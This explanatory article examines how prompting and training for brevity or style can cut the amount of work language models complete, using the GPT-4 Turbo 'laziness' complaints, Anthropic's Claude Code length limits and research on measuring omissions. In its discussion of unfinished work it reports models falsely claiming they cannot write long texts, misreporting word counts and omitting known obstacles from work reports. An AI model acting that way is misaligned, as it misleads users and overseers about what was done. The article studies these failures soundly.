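# How prompting and training for style change the amount of work an AI model does

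## Style, work and how one can affect the other

Developers and users of language models often try to get shorter replies, a warmer tone, fewer bullet points, or a fixed format that another program can read. These changes in presentation sometimes also change how much of the task the model completes.

Suppose a programmer gives a model a file containing twelve functions (named blocks of code, each doing one job), asks for all twelve in another programming language, and adds "keep it brief". The model might send back any of these:

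- Twelve converted functions and nothing else.
- Twelve converted functions with an introduction, a comment on nearly every line and a closing summary.
- Seven converted functions, then a comment in the code: "the remaining five follow the same pattern".

The two replies with twelve functions differ only in *style*, which is how an answer is presented, including its length, wording, tone and format. They contain the same *work*, which is what the task requires and the model delivers, such as completed parts, passed tests, correct claims and checks. The reply with seven functions is also short, but it leaves the programmer five functions to write. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo complained about this fault.

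*Style pressure* is any instruction, training example or reward meant to change style. *Leakage* is a change in the work that style pressure causes when the task stays the same. If the model skips five functions whether or not anyone mentions brevity, that isn't leakage, because style pressure didn't cause it. Nor is it leakage when the model does only seven functions because the programmer asked for the seven hardest, since that request changes the task. Measuring leakage therefore requires comparing the model's work on the same task with and without the style pressure.

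### When less text is no loss

A shorter answer can be better than a longer one. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 benchmark problems to 31 models and picked out the 115 on which small models had beaten large ones. When he limited answers to under 50 words in mathematics and 10 words in reading comprehension, the large models' accuracy on those problems rose by 26 percentage points. This gain may overstate the benefit of brevity, because Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done poorly, and almost any change of prompt might have raised such low scores. Brevity did not help the large models catch up at all on one set of reading questions that require combining several sentences.

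Automatic checks can also report missing work that people do not find. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tests a method for shortening answers without retraining the model. An automatic judge marked requested information as missing in 22.9% of the shortened answers, against 12.6% of the ordinary ones. People inspected 24 shortened answers and judged none incomplete. At the judge's rate, five or six of 24 randomly chosen shortened answers should have been missing information.

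Sometimes the user wants less, and a length limit is part of the task. OpenAI suggests requests such as "Write a 50-word summary", and a model that leaves out minor points to fit that limit has done what the user asked. But if a user asks for twelve functions and adds "Keep it brief", few programmers would take that as permission to leave out five of them.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

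A language model reads and writes text in tokens, small units that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. It writes one token at a time, and everything already written influences what comes next.

Developers usually add a system prompt to the user's message, a set of standing instructions that applies to every conversation and that the user may never see. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, combines the message with the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any open files. The model receives all of this as one request, so a rule about tone and an instruction to convert twelve functions arrive in the same stream of tokens.

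What comes out has three parts:

- **Hidden reasoning.** Many current models write out working that the user does not see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a sample response in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The customer pays for them all the same.
- **Actions.** A model with tools can open files, search the web or run tests.
- **The visible answer.** In long tasks this includes progress notes between actions as well as the final reply.

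A request for brevity usually applies only to the visible answer, and the companies offer separate controls for the answer's length. OpenAI has one setting for reasoning effort and another for verbosity, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, changing verbosity leaves the model's approach to reasoning mostly the same. But OpenAI's *API deployment checklist* describes verbosity as a way to balance brevity against completeness, which implies that the setting can affect content as well as presentation.

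Anthropic's effort setting mainly controls how much work the model does. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, it barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, and the company tells developers to set length and tone in the prompt. Lower effort leads to fewer actions, and at the lowest level the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. A developer who lowers effort has asked for less work, so the reduction is not a side effect of a style change. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also separates style from work. It offers one set of sample prompts for writing style and another for seeing a task through, which includes an instruction not to settle for a partial solution.

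### How training shapes both style and work

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, and each common method can simultaneously change the model's style and how much work it does.

*Instruction tuning* trains a model on example requests paired with good answers. The examples don't separate an answer's substance from its style, so if most of the thorough answers open with "Certainly!" and use a bulleted list, the model learns the opening, the list and the thoroughness together.

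In *preference training*, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. With either approach, the model can pick up features that merely accompany quality. For example, people often prefer longer answers because they contain more, and the reward model learns to favour length beyond what the content justifies, which is called *length bias*.

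*Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* replaces the learned score with a test. The model tries to solve a mathematics problem or write a program, software checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A correct answer gets the same reward at any length unless the developer adds a *length penalty*, which lowers the reward as the answer gets longer.

### Four routes from style to lost work

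Prompting or training a model for style could reduce the work it does in four ways. These differ in where the loss appears and what reverses it, so a developer who knows both can often tell which one is operating.

| Route | Where the loss should appear | What should bring the work back |
|---|---|---|
| The removed words were doing the reasoning or carrying the content | In base models as well as tuned ones; more loss as more text goes | Space to reason elsewhere, or a looser limit if content was lost |
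| The style cue triggers a learned habit of answering briefly | In tuned models, even under rules that restrict neither length nor content | Doing the task first and restyling the result afterwards |
| One reward pays for both style and work | After training, even when the prompt says nothing about style; worst where the reward measures work poorly | A smaller style reward, or a better check on the work |
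| The style training data pull the model away from the task | After training, mainly on tasks the style examples neglect | Style examples with complete answers, mixed with ordinary tasks |

#### The words were needed

A model that works through a problem in its visible answer needs that text, because each step becomes input to the next. When Hakim allowed only the final answer, accuracy declined for both large and small models. Hidden reasoning should reduce this kind of loss. But if an answer needs twelve functions, a strict enough length limit will exclude some of them, however carefully the model has thought.

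The notes a model writes between actions may also affect its work. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the line, in combination with other prompt changes, hurt coding quality. Anthropic's engineers found this by *ablation*, removing lines of the prompt to see the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The line did not limit hidden reasoning or the number of actions. The drop alone doesn't show why quality fell. Longer notes may have been helping the model keep track of the task, or the instruction to be terse may have also changed how it worked.

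#### The cue triggers a short answer

Rules that forbid very little can still make a model's answers much less comprehensive. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) took 40 requests for explanation, advice or analysis and added small prohibitions, such as a ban on commas or the word "the". Judges compared the answers side by side with unrestricted ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, comprehensiveness ratings fell by 17% to 48% across seven instruction-tuned models. The same rules had small and inconsistent effects on three base models, one of which improved slightly.

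A comma carries no facts, so the loss of needed words is a poor explanation for why answers get shorter when commas are banned. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried *two-pass generation*, in which the model answers freely and then rewrites its answer under the rule. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, kept 49% of their normal length when the model had to obey the rule from the start and 96% when it rewrote afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, from Alibaba, the figures were 13% and 59%. The models could evidently write much fuller answers without the banned items. The comparison is not quite even, because the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive and the ordinary prompt did not. The figures also count words rather than facts.

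The same experimenters could predict an answer's length from the model's internal state before it had written anything, and they took this as a sign that the model settles on a short answer in advance. That evidence is weaker because only some of the prompts contained a rule, so a predictor that merely detected the rule would do well on any model whose answers the rule shortened.

Ordinary company style rules had similar effects. Telling Qwen-2.5-7B to leave out its conversational opening cut the average answer from 448 words to 113. A plain-language rule also led to a large drop, but Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues consider that result partly confounded, because someone who asks for plain language may want less technical detail.

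In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of requirements that called for no change in style. They took tasks a model had already solved, extracted features of the successful answer, such as its word count or tone, and added them to the request as requirements, so the earlier answer would have satisfied every one. With five such requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91% of the tasks on average across mathematics, question answering and code, and several open models solved 65% to 80%.

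Part of that drop comes from the design, because a set of only solved tasks leaves no room for improvement. When Qi and colleagues only reworded the mathematics problems to make them longer, six models lost 2 to 7 points. Adding the requirements lowered those models' scores by a further 3 to 8 points. This further drop could reflect a learned response to style cues, but it could also reflect distraction, because the models gave a larger share of their attention to the requirements in failed attempts than in successful ones.

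#### One reward pays for both

Training for style can also put a price on work. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the length penalty. If five of the twelve functions take 60 tokens each, leaving them out saves 300 tokens, which is worth 12 points when λ is 4. Training then favours the incomplete reply whenever the reward model deducts fewer than 12 points for the missing functions. A reward model that reliably detected the gap and deducted heavily for it would prevent this.

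The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy on open trivia questions fell, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. With λ at zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that penalising length pushed the training towards sounding sure, which the reward model also scored highly. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, but that alone would not explain the extra confidence.

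#### The training data pull the model away

A developer who wants a terse model might train it on thousands of terse answers. If those answers are mostly replies to casual questions, the model gets no practice at long tasks in the new style, and its skill at them may fade. If some of the examples leave out parts of the code, the model learns to do the same. In both cases the loss comes from what the examples contain, so terse examples that include all the work the task requires should avoid much of it.

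Qi and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on whether training for style reduces the work a model does. They compared models built on the same Qwen2.5 base and found that performance dropped more under added requirements in models trained on long worked examples than in those trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training method seems to affect how much a style requirement reduces a model's work. But the comparison cannot show that style data caused the drop, because the examples taught reasoning and the models came from different developers.

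## Recognising unfinished work and tracing its cause

A developer usually starts with an incomplete answer and has to work back to the cause. A style instruction is one possible cause, but the answer may also have hit the output limit, or the model may have lost part of the request during a long session.

### What missing work looks like

When a model leaves code unfinished, it often writes the first line of a function and then a comment such as "…add logic here…" or "…include original method body…". Both examples come from *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, an article by the developer of Aider, a program that edits code with language models. Such comments do the most damage in an existing file, where they can replace working code. A text search will find them, but finding a function that the model shortened without leaving a comment requires comparing the code's size before and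 after.

In a list, the sign of unfinished work is having fewer items than requested. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values. It gave five and didn't mention the rest. The answer still scored 0.90 out of 1 on their automatic check for expected keywords and ideas. An answer can cover nearly every expected theme with too few items, so it is safer to count the items.

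Ma and Liu's other two prompts also got incomplete answers. One named several topics in quantum physics, and both GPT-4o and a reasoning model from DeepSeek left out Bell's inequalities, which the prompt had explicitly requested. The other asked for a 1,000-word essay, but GPT-4o wrote 326 words and the DeepSeek model 130. When Ma and Liu added an instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, the essays grew to 988 and 712 words, although they also raised the setting that controls randomness, so the instruction may not explain the whole increase. The same change made GPT-4o's answer to the list-of-challenges prompt slightly shorter.

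This is weak evidence about how common the problem is, because it comes from three prompts and two families of models. It is even weaker evidence about the cause. Ma and Liu suggest that training had biased the models towards short answers, but they did not compare models with different training. They did not ask for brevity in any of their prompts.

Requests for very long texts can fail in other ways. A user who asks for a full translation may get a summary of the original, or a few translated pages and an offer to continue. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words and found two kinds of partial refusal. Some answers ended early, and in others the model declined to write the text, sometimes falsely claiming that it couldn't. These responses became much more common above 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they made up over 10%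 of answers on average.

Output caps explain little of this. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or close to the maximum for models with lower limits. Apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models, the models that fell short stopped well before their limits. Later training can't be the only cause either, because a base model also refused some requests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also measures length, which is only a rough guide to the amount of work done, since a 5,000-word story can be complete even if the user wanted 8,000.

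In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to add a word count to its answer. Models that fell short of a long target tended to overestimate how much they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported counts that matched the request even when its text did not. A model's own account of its work, such as "all twelve functions converted", therefore needs checking too.

The hardest sign to spot is an omission from the final report. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task with tools, cannot run a test because a file is missing. If its report leaves that out, the user will probably assume that the test passed. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".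 Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this from the highlights of OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

*OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also writes more concisely by default. Comparing the model with its predecessor cannot show whether this conciseness caused its reports to leave out the obstacles, because the two models differ in many other ways.

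### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing code

The best-known complaints about unfinished work concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released as a preview in November 2023. Programmers who asked for complete code reported getting outlines with comments in place of code, and many called the model lazy. OpenAI replied on X in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. In January 2024 it released a new preview version intended to leave fewer tasks unfinished.

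Aider's developer built a benchmark to measure the problem. Aider already had a test set of 133 small programming exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo left code out of only two or three of them, the ones with the most code. So he searched nine popular open-source Python projects for larger files and turned 89 of them into tasks. In each task, the model had to take one function out of a class (a bundle of related functions and data) and turn it into a standalone function without changing what it did.

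This job suits a test for missing work because the function should come out about the same size as it went in. The benchmark software checked four things:

- The edited file was still valid Python.
- The function now existed outside the class.
- It contained about as many elements of code as the original.
- The class had shrunk by about that amount and no more.

A model that replaced the function's body with a comment would fail the third check. The checks do not prove that the new code works, as Aider's article acknowledges, but they catch the fault users were complaining about.

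GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks when it had to quote each passage it was changing and then write the replacement. The developer then asked for the edits as unified diffs, a standard format that marks each line to remove with a minus sign and each line to add with a plus sign. The score rose to 61%, and the number of tasks with placeholder comments fell from 12 to 4.

Most of that improvement probably had little to do with those comments. A rise from 20% to 61% means about 36 more tasks passed, while the number with placeholder comments fell by only eight. The rest of the gain may have come from edits that fitted the original file better, or from the model writing out in full functions that it had previously shortened without a comment. Other tests by Aider support the first explanation. The prompt for the new format told the model to rewrite whole blocks of code instead of scattered lines,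 and without that advice editing errors rose by 30% to 50%. The program also repaired faulty diffs before applying them, and switching off the repairs led to nine times as many errors on the older set of exercises.

An earlier version of GPT-4, from June 2023, improved in the same way, from 26% to 59%. It could not have scored above 72%, because the files in the remaining tasks were too large for its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Even so, it did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo in the old format, which fits the users' impression that the newer model was worse. However, Aider's developer designed the tasks to bring out GPT-4 Turbo's fault, which biases the comparison against GPT-4 Turbo.

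Users had meanwhile been sharing their own remedies. They told the model that they were blind or had no hands, promised it a $2,000 tip, or described a traumatic fear of truncated code. Aider's developer put these appeals into one prompt and got lower scores in both formats. He also tried telling the model to be tireless and diligent, which helped far less than changing the format.

His explanation is that a diff resembles data for another program, and that models are more rigorous when they write for a program than when they talk to a person. Nobody has tested that directly or shown why GPT-4 Turbo left code out. Training for shorter answers is a plausible cause, but the benchmark can't confirm it because it compared formats, and a format can reduce omissions without being related to their cause.

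### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Much more is known about a later episode because Anthropic investigated its own changes. In early March 2026, users began reporting that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the reports to three separate changes, only the last of which involved style pressure.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
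| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and the company went back to a higher default.

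The second change was meant to save money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working while losing its record of why it had made earlier choices. Someone looking only at the output could easily have mistaken this for carelessness.

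Anthropic introduced the length limits with Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than earlier models. Anthropic says this wordiness helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. The company tried to reduce it through training, changes to how the program displays reasoning, and the system prompt. The line it added to the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. Only the limit on final replies had an exception for tasks that need more detail.

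Anthropic tested the new prompt internally for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen, and released the prompt on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, its engineers then ran more ablations with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

The length limits can explain only some of the complaints, which began in early March. The limits were in force for about four days at the end of the complaint period, so any decline that people noticed in March had another cause.

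Anthropic did not name the evaluation that showed the 3% drop or give a margin of error. When engineers check several lines against many evaluations, some scores will fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop, and a paired statistical test, which compares results task by task, could have helped show whether the drop was real. The limits were also in use for only four days, which is too short to show how much they affected real projects.

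The company says that the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the limits might have done little harm alone. Suppose a prompt gains two rules, one limiting length and one telling the model not to repeat code that the user already has. The model converts all twelve functions in a file under either rule alone, but under both it converts only eight and refers the user to the original file for the rest. Removing either rule brings back the missing four, so a tester who removes only one will blame that one. To find the interaction, the tester has to run the task with neither rule, with each rule alone and with both.

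Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised to apply changes intended for one model only to that model. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More of the company's staff will use exactly the same version as the public, because differences between the internal and public versions had helped to hide the fault that deleted reasoning.

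Of these, the broader evaluations and the line-by-line tests address the length limits most directly. The original prompt had already gone through weeks of testing, so running the same evaluations for longer might have found nothing. Aider's developer had a similar problem with his small exercises, which barely showed a fault that was obvious in larger files.

### Finding the cause

Changing one thing at a time on the same task separates the possible causes. The first checks below need little more than the existing records.

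1. **List the required parts and reproduce the failure.** For the file of twelve functions, the list is their names. Run the unchanged request several times, because a model's answers vary, and record which functions are missing each time. Note the model's version and the date on which the trouble began. If the failure happened inside a product, try the same task through the provider's programming interface with a plain prompt. The three changes to Claude Code did not affect customers who used Anthropic's models that way, so a comparison would have pointed to the product.

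2. **Check whether the answer hit an output limit.** Programming interfaces usually return a reason for stopping with each answer, and one of the possible reasons is that the answer reached the maximum number of tokens. An answer that breaks off in the middle of a line suggests the same thing. If the model instead finishes neatly with "the remaining five follow the same pattern", a cap is less likely. Hidden reasoning can use up the allowance as well, so a short visible answer doesn't rule a cap out. Raise the limit and run the task again.

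3. **Check the effort setting.** A user may be on a lower setting without having chosen it. After the default in Claude Code changed, Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting clearer, and most users still stayed on medium. Run the task at higher effort with the same prompt, and leave a generous output limit, since more reasoning uses more tokens. If the missing functions return, the lower effort setting probably explains the loss. But extra reasoning can also make up for a harmful style instruction, so repeat the later steps at the original setting before ruling that instruction out.

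4. **Check whether the model still had the whole request.** Long sessions can outgrow the context window, and many programs then replace earlier material with a summary. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Codex can now keep notes across context windows to reduce the loss. Look at what the program actually sent to the model on the turn that failed, or start a new session with the full task and all the necessary files. If the model then does everything, the old session was probably at fault.

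Session length alone is a less likely cause of unfinished work when the information is still in the conversation. Ma and Liu gave models twelve facts, then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text per turn. The DeepSeek model still recalled all twelve facts after 200 turns, as did GPT-4o when its test ended at turn 142. But repeating a fact is easier than using it in a complicated task, so this result doesn't rule out session length as a cause.

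5. **Remove the style instruction and change nothing else.** If the missing functions come back in repeated runs, the instruction was probably contributing. If other lines arrived at the same time, test the combinations as well. Old instructions deserve suspicion after a change of model. Southern reports that OpenAI suggests revisiting "be concise" prompts for GPT-6.2 Astra, because a line written to restrain a wordier model may now push too hard.

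6. **Put an unrelated rule in its place.** The style instruction may have done harm simply by being one more thing to follow. Replace it with a rule of similar length that has nothing to do with style, such as a naming convention for files. If the functions disappear again, the number of instructions is the more likely cause. If they stay, the loss has more to do with what the style instruction asked for. This check matters because Qi and colleagues found that models solved fewer tasks even when the added requirements called for no change to a successful answer.

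Giving a model many instructions at once can make it much less likely to follow them all. Ma and Liu cite an experiment by Harada and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions only about 15% of the time. If the instructions were independent and equally hard, the model would have about an 83% chance of following each one (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.15). Having the model check its answer against the instructions and correct it about doubled the success rate. Another remedy is to delete instructions that no longer serve a purpose. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* recommends reviewing task prompts and files of standing instructions to avoid bloated context.

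7. **If none of this brings the work back, consider the model's training.** Someone outside the company can run the same tasks on an older version, but that comparison has the same weakness as the one between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. The developer can do better by training two copies that differ only in the style reward. Lamparth and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they set their length penalty to zero and left the rest of the training alone.

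## Measuring whether a style change reduced the work

A few runs are often enough to trace one incomplete answer to its cause. To find out whether a new style instruction reduces the work in general, a developer needs a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. Scoring is the harder part, because many common measures depend on style as well as work.

### The procedure

1. Fix the tasks. They should resemble what users ask for, including the long requests, because short exercises can hide omissions, as Aider's did. Include tasks that the model sometimes fails, so that scores can rise as well as fall.

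2. Write down what each task requires before anyone sees an answer. For the file of twelve functions, that means twelve names and a test for each. Mark which parts are essential.

3. Run every task with and without the style change. Keep the model version, effort setting, tools, output limit and the rest of the prompt the same. Run the old prompt twice as well, to see how many tasks change their result by chance.

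4. Score style and work separately. The style score shows whether the change took effect at all. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues banned colons, for example, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed in only 66% of its answers. If the model mostly ignores a rule, a small loss of work reveals little about what obeying it would cost.

5. Restore the old style and change only the effort setting. This tests the effect in the other direction: the developer changes the amount of work on purpose and looks for a change in style. It also tests the tasks. If the work score stays the same at much lower effort, the tasks may be too easy to reveal a loss from style either. Record the setting with every result. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, from a site that ranks models by users' votes, lists Claude Opus 5 at high and at max effort as separate entries.

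The list in step 2 should come from the task, not from an earlier answer, even a good one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can spot missing facts in medical notes, which requires such lists. The researchers checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore built their lists from the transcripts.

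They also found that models disagree about which facts matter. Two models grading the importance of the same details had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.66 with a written grading guide, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different details, so the guide may not explain the whole rise.

### Calculating leakage

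Give each answer a work score from 0 to 1, such as the share of required items it contains. Leakage is the average paired difference over the *n* tasks:

leakage = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (work score with the style change − work score without it)

A negative number means the model did less of the work after the style change. If the model converts all twelve functions under the old prompt and seven under the new one, that task contributes 7/12 − 12/12, or about −0.42. When tasks can only pass or fail, the formula reduces to the number of tasks that pass only after the change minus the number that pass only before it, divided by *n*.

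Comparing results on the same task with and without the style change removes the variation caused by some tasks being much harder than others. Gains on short questions may still cancel losses on long ones in the average, so it helps to report gains and losses separately for each kind of task.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it records | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
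| Tests passed | Whether the result works | Missing parts that no test exercises, such as a warning to the user |
| Required items present | Which listed parts the answer contains | The quality of each part, and anything left off the list |
| Claim coverage against an earlier answer | Which earlier claims survive | Counts dropped padding as lost work and ignores new claims |
| Independent judging | The quality of one answer on a scale | Moderate losses, because most answers get similar high scores |
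| Pairwise judging | Which of two answers is better, or by how much | May reward length, confidence or position |
| Length-controlled win rate | An estimate of which answer would win at equal length | Real losses that come with shorter answers |

#### Tests and lists of required items

When a program can test the result, the answer's writing style doesn't affect the score. Each function should have its own test, because a single pass-or-fail result for the whole file would score a failing file with eleven working functions the same as one with none. Tests don't detect what an agent leaves out of its final report.

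Someone has to check written answers against the list of required items, and developers often have a model do it. Fox and colleagues show that how developers set up this check matters a great deal. They paired correct medical notes with copies containing one error and tested eight designs of judge. A judge succeeded when it scored the flawed copy below the correct one, so guessing would succeed half the time. The judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact.

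Rewording the question, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped. When the model did this in separate steps, it flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. When it did everything in one request, it flagged 37% and 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions. A developer who has already written the list of facts can have the model do only the checking, which leaves less for it to get wrong.

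Models can miss deletions even when given the complete text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a shortened copy and asked what was missing. According to Fox and colleagues, the models scored, on average, less than half as well on deletions as on insertions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *AbsenceBench* also notes that simple rules can solve its tasks. If text or code should stay identical through a change, an ordinary file-comparison program is a safer check than a judge.

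#### Claim coverage

Explanations and advice rarely have an obvious list of parts, so one substitute is to break an answer written without the style rule into separate claims and count how many appear in the restyled answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this for eight of their prompts. GPT-4o extracted 11 to 20 claims from each unrestricted answer, then looked for each one in the answers written under small prohibitions, accepting paraphrases. Across 192 pairs, the restricted answers kept 50% of the claims and 49% of the length.

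Answers without bullet points were 89% as long as the originals but kept only 58% of their claims, so the restriction did more than shorten the wording. This doesn't show that 42% of the useful content was lost, because answers of nearly the original length must contain something else in place of the missing claims, and the method doesn't count new claims.

The results for Mistral-7B suggest that the replacements were sometimes just as good. Its answers without bullet points were slightly longer than the originals and kept 59% of the claims. On the full set of 40 prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated such answers 5% more comprehensive than the originals, and GPT-4o rated them 3% less comprehensive. A model also makes somewhat different points each time it answers the same question. Measuring how many of one unrestricted answer's claims appear in another would show how much of the apparent loss is ordinary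 variation.

Coverage can also give a higher score to the worse way of shortening an answer. *Say Less, Mean Better* compared its method for producing concise answers with cutting off the original answers at the same length. The cut answers kept 58% of the original content and the concise ones 37%. But the automatic judge rated 77% of the concise answers complete and only 40% of the cut ones, even when the cut answers were trimmed back to the last full sentence. Much of an ordinary answer may be repetition or background the user didn't request, and coverage counts all of it as work. Measuring coverage against a list drawn up from the task, instead of against the original answer, avoids this problem.

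#### Independent and pairwise judging

A judge model can score each answer alone (independent judging) or compare two answers side by side (pairwise judging). Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used both methods, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on the same model's answers with and without the prohibitions. Independent scores fell by 3.5% on average and pairwise scores by 23.4%. For the ban on bullet points, independent judging showed no loss, while pairwise judging showed a loss of 12.9%.

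According to the researchers, a judge who sees only the shorter answer has nothing to compare it with, so the answer scores well because each sentence is accurate and well formed. This is probably part of the reason, but the two judges also answered different questions. The independent judge rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was told to ignore formatting. The pairwise judge rated comprehensiveness and usefulness, and was told to use the full scale and to count "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness. A fair test of the two methods would give both judges the same criteria.

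Other experiments support the idea that independent scores hide differences. In *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models propose hypotheses, judges gave at least 4 out of 5 to 95% to 98% of the answers in scientific fields. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 pairs in which one answer made appropriate use of a user's personal history and the other did not. Independent scores put the right answer ahead in 63% of pairs and tied in 36%, while pairwise judges chose correctly in 89%. By these figures, pairwise judging detected more of the differences but also favored the wrong answer more often, in 11% of pairs compared with about 1% for independent scores.

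Adding tasks cannot fully make up for relying on one independent judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine judge models gave to dozens of systems, each a model with a particular prompt. In simplified form, the error in comparing systems is:

error variance = (A ÷ number of tasks) + (B ÷ number of judges) + smaller terms

The systems' relative scores vary from task to task and from judge to judge. With a single judge, adding tasks does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. A judge that favors long answers will mark down answers from a terse prompt on task after task, so a second judge may help more than another hundred tasks.

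Anand found that, at the benchmarks' usual sizes, the smallest difference independent scores could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points, which is below that range. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and results were better when only the six current models judged. Disagreement between judges almost disappeared in pairwise judging, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for this.

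A preference for style is harder to remove. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that a judge had rejected, making them more assertive, more flattering or wordier. This reversed about 35% of verdicts when judges compared two answers directly, and 9% when they scored each answer separately. Some reversals may have been deserved, because the rewriting could have improved the answers. But in a second experiment, judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and software confirmed that both answers followed all of them. The separate scores tied in at least 85% of cases, while judges comparing the answers directly declared a tie in at most 7%. All the judges were open models from Meta and Alibaba, now a generation or more old. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise found that two OpenAI models kept picking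 winners between answers whose separate scores did not differ significantly, and that their choices often changed when they judged the same pair again.

Style bias in the judge is a serious problem when measuring leakage, because the two answers in each pair differ in style by design. If the judge prefers wordy answers, that preference pushes every comparison in the same direction and looks like lost work. A developer can test for this by restyling some of the old answers without removing anything, checking them against the list of required items, and asking the judge to compare them with the originals. If the judge consistently prefers the originals, it is favoring their style. A judge that passes may still be unsafe as a source of training rewards, because a test on fixed answers doesn't show what a model will learn to exploit.

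#### Checking the judge against people

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues recruited ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering to check their automatic judges. The raters compared 960 pairs of answers in random order, without knowing which answer had followed a rule or what the rules were. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 on four criteria about information (coverage, comprehensiveness, correctness and helpfulness) and two about presentation (conciseness and readability).

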